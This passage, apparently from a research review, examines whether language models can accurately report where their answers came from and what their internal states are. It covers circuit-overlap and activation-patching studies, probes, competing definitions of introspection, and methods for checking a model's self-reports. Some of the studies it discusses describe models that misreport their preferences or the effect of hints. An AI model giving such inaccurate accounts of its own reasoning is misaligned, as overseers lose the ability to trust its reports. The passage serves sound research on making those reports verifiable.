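Atkinson and colleagues then used the early and late versions to build 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same new character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained component mattered for choosing and for reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but it depended most on layer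 49 in the inaccurate ones.

They confirmed the overlap by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't reliably classify a single model, let alone a single report. It also concerns preferences, which are stored in the model's weights and apply to every choice, so the model can report them in a new conversation, whereas the source of an answer belongs to one event in one context. To study sources, researchers would have to compare the components that carry an answer from a document with those that produce the report. For example, they could check whether disabling the retrieval heads that copied the answer also changes the report.

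Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison for hints. They copied activations from one question into another, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation of the hint's effect. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the model whose explanations had tracked changes in its behavior, and at 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty on changing its answers.

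Some correlation is expected because the answer and the explanation both depend on the question and hint, so changing how the model represents these can affect both. The gap between 0.89 and 0.53 suggests that the first model's explanations share more with the process that produces its answers. Guo and colleagues claim only that the explanations match behavior, not that the model has full access to its own computations.

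Other evidence shows that what a model represents can be separate from what it writes. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which of a model's internal features make a probe detect a concept and which determine the model's next word. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only to a toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word on any prompt. Removing the features that mattered only to the next word changed that word on every prompt but barely affected the probe's score.

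The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word on 25% of prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same intervention had almost no effect on the score.

A source signal could likewise exist without affecting what a model writes about its sources. But none of the four concepts Palit and colleagues tested was the source of an answer, and they measured how the models continued a text rather than asking them about the concepts. A direct question could make a model use information that doesn't affect its ordinary writing.

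### What counts as introspection?

Whether any of these results show introspection depends on the definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" one, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and if a causal process links the two. This definition doesn't require the model to have direct or special access to itself.

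Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this standard is too weak, because a model could meet it by drawing conclusions from its own transcript that anyone else could draw too. They require the process to be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models tried to infer temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The models did no better for themselves than for other models.

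*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to information if its internal states encode that information but an observer who sees only the input and output text can't reliably recover it.

The source reports in *Context or Knowledge* could meet the lightweight definition if the stored signal represents the answer's source. They wouldn't meet the stricter definitions, at least on those prompts, because an outsider who sees that the document is about snow can tell just as reliably that "Paris" didn't come from it.

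Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead reserves "introspection" for access to internal states and prefers "self-modeling" for a model's predictions of its own behavior. Under these definitions, the hint experiments by Li and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues would test self-modeling.

For a user deciding whether to check a document, a well-founded guess about the source serves as well as an internal record if developers have measured accuracy on similar cases. Guesses are less reliable in new kinds of cases because they rely on patterns that may no longer hold. The models that Tang and colleagues trained with overwritten signals also reported natural values more accurately than ordinary fine-tuned models, and their advantage grew on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. If this holds for source reports, a report that draws on the right signal would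 remain accurate in more situations.

### Three ways to back up a report

Developers and users who don't want to take a model's word for its sources have three main options.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the model without the source | At least one more answer for each source tested | Misses a source if the fact is repeated elsewhere or the model already knows it |
| Attach a probe | Labeled training data and access to hidden states, then very little per answer | May detect that a passage contains the answer, whether or not the model used it |
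| Rely on a trained statement | One round of training, then a few extra tokens per answer | Less reliable for kinds of sources missing from training, and may be a guess |

A rerun is the only one of the three that directly measures influence, and anyone who can run the model can do it. Its cost rises quickly when the possible influences aren't known in advance. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations each tested 5 to 15 edits to a prompt, with many responses per edit. An investigation cost about $1 to $2 when Claude Opus ran it, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model.

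Probes take little compute to run, but the score for a single answer is hard to trust, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. A developer would also have to check a probe separately on each model, because models represent information differently.

Tools that go further than probes and describe a model's hidden states in words haven't solved the problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read hidden states and had it predict whether an edit to the prompt would change another model's behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. One tool's free-form descriptions contained a causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

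Such descriptions may also draw on the original text or the describing model's own knowledge instead of the hidden states. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods in which one model describes another's hidden states. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% with the better of two methods. It scored the same when given only the original text, without the hidden states. When the describing model had learned facts that the other model hadn't, its answers often drew on those facts. A source-tracking tool could therefore report where the describing model would have found the answer instead of where the other model found it.

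A statement the model has been trained to make is the easiest option to use, since it appears with the answer and needs no access to the model's internals. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* recommends a further check when the stakes are high, as do Zhou and colleagues.

Reruns can't show which source the model used if it learned the fact in training or if several passages state it. A probe, or a statement the model is trained to make about its source, might identify the source correctly in these cases, but developers would need another way to check the result, such as tracing the attention heads that copied the answer.
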